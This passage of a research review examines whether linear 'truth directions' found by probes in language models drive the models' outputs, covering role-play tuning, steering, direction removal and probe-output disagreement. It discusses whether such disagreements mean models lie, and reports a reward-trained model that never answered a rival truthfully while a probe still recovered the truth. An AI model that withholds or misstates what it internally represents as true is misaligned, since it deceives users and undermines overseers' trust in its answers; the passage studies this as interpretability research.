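Sturgeon and colleagues found that lightly tuning a model to play a historical character barely changed the truth scores of that character's false beliefs, whereas the scores from Ghosh's probes did shift. The studies used different statements and created the role in different ways, and either difference could explain why the results diverge. Both support the more important conclusion that a role can change what a model asserts without working mainly through the truth direction.

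I think this damages the byproduct explanation less than it seems to. To predict what a scholar would write in 1500, a model needs information about what people believed then, and relying on the truth would make its predictions worse. The small arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues kept both the true and the false answer available and selected between them according to the speaker. A large model that did the same would have little use for a truth signal when predicting the scholar's answers, but the signal could still help when the accuracy of one claim helps to predict the next. A better test of the explanation would be to remove the truth direction from Llama 3 8B and check whether false sentences still lower the probability of the right answer.

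*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. One model trained with rewards never answered a rival truthfully, although a linear probe could still recover the truth. Weak steering left the number of truthful answers at 0 out of 1,000, which limits any increase to about 0.3 percentage points. The test could not have detected a decrease, because the number started at zero. The rewards presumably taught the model to ignore the truth when answering rivals, so the result is better evidence about that training than about text prediction.

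### When the probe and the output disagree

Probes are often more accurate than a model's answers, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Kevin Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether disagreements between probes and models' answers looked like lying. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe indicated that he is not.

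If models encoded correct answers that they did not output, the probe should be confidently right and the output confidently wrong on many questions. Liu, Casper and colleagues found no notable cluster of such cases. In many cases, the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they were confidently right more often. Sometimes the probe did better on some questions and the output on others, and a weighted combination of the two was more accurate than either.

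Adding the output to the probe improves the result, which would not happen if the output simply followed the signal that the probe reads. The two seem to depend on partly different information, which fits Ghosh's two routes. Some of the difference may arise, though, because the probes' confidence was fitted to labelled examples and the outputs' was not.

Several of the base models Laubrock tested also made little use of the signal when answering questions about negated statements, even though it could be read almost perfectly. This result is harder to explain away than the role-playing one because the models weren't asked to give wrong answers.

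### How the results could fit together

Spare copies of the signal would explain why adding a direction often has an effect while removing one has little. Ying and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each separated true from false on all their datasets, so a model may well have more than one copy. However, an earlier version of Marks and Tegmark's paper reports that, in LLaMA-13B, removing the few directions along which simple statements varied most left almost no truth information for a linear probe to find. Any copies in that model therefore can't have been spread widely. A removal test is more convincing if a newly fitted probe fails afterwards, because this shows that no linearly readable copy is left.

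The model might also use truth in a nonlinear form. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model on four tasks, with the task depending on how strongly the vector is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steer well on one task but steer on an unrelated third task when added together. So a vector that makes a model call false statements true might not be the model's own representation of truth, and deleting a direction might not delete everything the model uses. Hewitt trained his vectors to produce these effects, whereas most truth directions come from labelled statements without regard to the model's output. His results therefore show that such effects are possible, but don't show whether they occur with truth.

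A simpler possibility is that probes find something that accompanies the signal the model uses. A role could change one internal feature that affects both the probe's reading and the answer, just as low pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings rain, so that holding the needle still doesn't stop the rain. This would account for Ghosh's high correlations and small causal shares without any spare copies. It fits Marks and Tegmark's results less well, because there, changing what the probe measured did change the model's answers.

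Finally, models may use the truth signal mainly to set their confidence, as the one-layer transformer does. The 4.55-fold drop in Llama 3 is a change in confidence, and so are the small shifts that Ying and colleagues measured. A test that counts how often a model accepts a statement would miss most such changes, because a fall in the probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the verdict. That may partly explain why removing the directions had so little effect on the scholar's answers, though it can't explain how steering reversed verdicts in LLaMA-2.

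If this last account is right, most experiments have looked for use of the signal in cases where it helps prediction little. In the entropy calculation, when nearly all texts are true, tracking truth helps a great deal on the rare false ones and hardly at all on the rest. Removing the signal from a base model should therefore hardly affect its loss on accurate text but noticeably raise its loss on sentences that follow a falsehood. No one seems to have measured this in a large model on natural text.
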